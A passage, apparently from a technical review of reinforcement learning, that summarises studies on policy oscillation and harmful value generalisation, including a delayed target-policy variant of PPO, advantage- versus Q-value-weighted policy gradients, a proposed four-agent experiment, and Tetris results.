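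Small steps can stop a policy from jumping back and forth, as they did for the actor-critics in the oscillating example. Small steps do not help in the worst-case example, because going left looks better there under every mixed policy. An agent that takes smaller steps still reaches the same bad policy, but more slowly.

### Sampling the next policy's states

Sandhu and Parr propose moving the training data towards the states that the next policy will visit, instead of keeping the next policy close to the current one. Their starting point is a bound on the change in return:

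change in return ≥ (estimated gain − value error) / (1 − γ)

The estimated gain and the value error are both averages over the states and actions of the next policy. This matters on the right-hand path in the worst-case example, where the agent's estimates are exact for every state it visits and going left appears to gain 1. But the estimate for going left is too high by 3. Counting only the choice at A, without discounting, the return could change by 1 − 3 = −2, and it does when the agent switches.

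Their algorithm separates the policy it evaluates, called the target policy, from the behaviour policy that collects data:

1. The behaviour policy collects a batch of experience.
2. The agent uses this batch to estimate the values of the target policy, correcting for the difference between the two policies.
3. The agent improves the behaviour policy using those estimates.
4. If the value estimates have changed little for several rounds, the behaviour policy becomes the new target policy. Otherwise the target policy stays fixed. A maximum waiting time prevents the process from stalling.

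Sandhu and Parr prove that the new target policy improves on the old one if the estimated gain is large enough to cover two penalties. One is the value error on the training data, and the other depends on how much the behaviour policy changed in the final round. The agent can't measure the value error directly, so the algorithm uses the stability of its estimates as a substitute, although stable estimates can still be wrong.

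They tested the rule by adding it to PPO in a visual grid world with four rooms. Ordinary PPO overestimated the values along the left wall after about 50 rounds. By round 60 its policy was avoiding the bottom room, so it stopped collecting the data that would have corrected the estimates. Its performance later collapsed, then partly recovered as the policy learned to stay away from the affected states. The modified agent kept its first target policy until round 30 and made 40 target updates over 195 rounds. It also overestimated the values of some states, but it corrected them by continuing to visit those states, and it reached the optimal policy.

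Sandhu and Parr attribute PPO's collapse to poor generalisation by its value network. They also measured the value error on the next round's states and found that it spiked in PPO. This measurement makes Four Rooms a rare test that links a change in the learning rule to reduced harmful generalisation, although it is a single small environment.

The larger experiments covered 16 Atari games with five runs each, and 12 simulated control tasks from the Brax suite with 12 runs each. The static version updates the target policy at fixed intervals, while the dynamic version waits until the estimates are stable. Scores are percentages of PPO's score.

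| Version | Benchmark | Median score | Geometric mean score | Beat PPO | Size of each target-policy change, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Atari | 105.0 | 113.2 | 11 of 16 | 2.0 times |
| Static | Atari | 104.0 | 133.3 | 9 of 16 | 6.1 times |
| Dynamic | Brax | 100.2 | 103.2 | 6 of 12 | 1.1 times |
| Static | Brax | 97.4 | 93.4 | 5 of 12 | 14.9 times |

The dynamic version was significantly better than PPO in six Atari games and significantly worse in none, at a lenient 10 per cent significance level. The static version's high mean depends heavily on Asterix, where it scored 787 per cent of PPO's result, and falls to about 118 per cent without that game. On Brax neither version had a clear advantage, and Sandhu and Parr suspect that correcting for the difference between the two policies adds too much noise there.

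These results show that large policy changes can be safe when the data suit them, but not that better sampling can overcome features that merge the wrong states. In the worst-case example, suppose the agent chooses by looking one step ahead and its target policy is to move right. The behaviour policy moves left, and the estimates for B and C settle at 0 and −1. Because the estimates are now stable, the target policy changes to left.

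### When the learning rule changes what the network represents

The choice of learning rule can also affect the features. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) compared scaling each policy update by the action's Q-value with scaling it by the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the estimated value of the state. Both methods give the same policy gradient on average but behave differently on finite batches of data.

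In one test, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and take it to a door at the other. It observes its location and whether it has the key. During training it always starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key when it reaches the door. The agent can then learn to move right whenever it is near the door, regardless of whether it has the key. This policy fails if the agent starts near the door without the key.

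Suau calculated the Q-values and advantages beside the door for a representation that records only location. Under a random policy, the agent has the key on 83 per cent of its visits there.

| Moving right at the door | Q-value | Advantage, random policy | Advantage, policy 90% optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, the common case produces an update every time and the rare case produces none. With advantages, updates from the common case shrink as the policy improves, while the rare case strongly discourages moving right. Training therefore favours a network that distinguishes the two cases.

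Suau trained agents with PPO and REINFORCE in three small grid worlds, with ten runs per setting. Agents trained on either quantity did well from the usual starting positions, but only those trained on advantages also did well when forced off their usual paths. To see what agents in the corridor world relied on, he compared their action probabilities with and without the key at each location. The key affected the advantage-trained agents' actions more.

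Two further tests support his explanation. Normalising the advantages within each batch, which removes their natural scale, eliminated the benefit in the corridor. Larger batches, which contain more of the rare cases, improved Q-value training in two of the three environments.

These agents used policy-gradient methods, so the experiments do not show that Q-learning would benefit in the same way. The analysis also assumes that the agent estimates Q-values at least partly from actual returns. If a network instead estimated them from the same incomplete representation, the main theorem would no longer hold. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments. Still, the results make the two remedies harder to compare, because a new learning rule may work by producing better features.

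### An experiment that would separate the two remedies

A decisive experiment would train four agents, one for each combination of two feature sets and two learning rules. One feature set could come from ordinary value learning and the other from a method meant to reduce harmful generalisation. One rule could be standard on-policy evaluation with greedification, and the other could delay policy changes, as Sandhu and Parr's does. The features would have to stay frozen so that the learning rule could not alter them.

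Both encoders should have the same capacity, output the same number of features and learn from the same recorded data. They also need the same normalisation, because normalisation more than doubled one agent's score in Luo and colleagues' tests. Each agent should then get the same amount of new experience and tuning. Agents using different learning rules would collect different experience, so a second version should train all four agents on one shared data set.

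After each evaluation step, the researchers would run the proposed next policy in a separate copy of the environment, without giving the agent the data. From each state this policy reached, they would take the proposed action, follow the current policy to the end of the episode, and compare the average return with the agent's estimate. This would measure the value error in the states the next policy would visit.

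That error cannot be the only measurement. In the worst-case example, the estimate for going left is wrong by 3 just before the agent leaves the right path. Once the agent settles on the left, its next policy is also to go left, and the error is 0. The researchers would also need to record how often the policy switched, how its return compared with that of the best policy the features allow, and the error for actions the agent rejected.

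If the new features reduced errors and switching under both rules, that would be strong evidence for representation learning. If the new rule reduced them with both sets of features, the features would matter less. The benefit might also appear only when the new features and the new rule are combined.

Several published studies cover part of this design, but none of them varied both the features and the learning rule. Liu and colleagues compared several sets of frozen features, from networks of the same size, under one learning rule. Lu and colleagues compared learning rules on the same random features. Sandhu and Parr compared two rules using the same network architecture and measured the error on the next policy's states in Four Rooms, but the features changed during training.

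Tetris comes closest to a test of changing both the features and the learning rule, though only across separate studies. Bertsekas reports that early policy iteration with three features averaged about 40 points. With 22 features, policy iteration and other methods averaged 3,000 to 6,000. A random search over the weights of the same 22 features, which judged each setting by how well it played, reached 600,000 to 900,000. The features could therefore support a far better policy than the value-based methods found.

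Bertsekas sees oscillation between poor policies as the likely explanation. But a policy-gradient method with the same 22 features also scored only a few thousand, so oscillation may not account for the whole gap. The studies also differed in training data and computing time.
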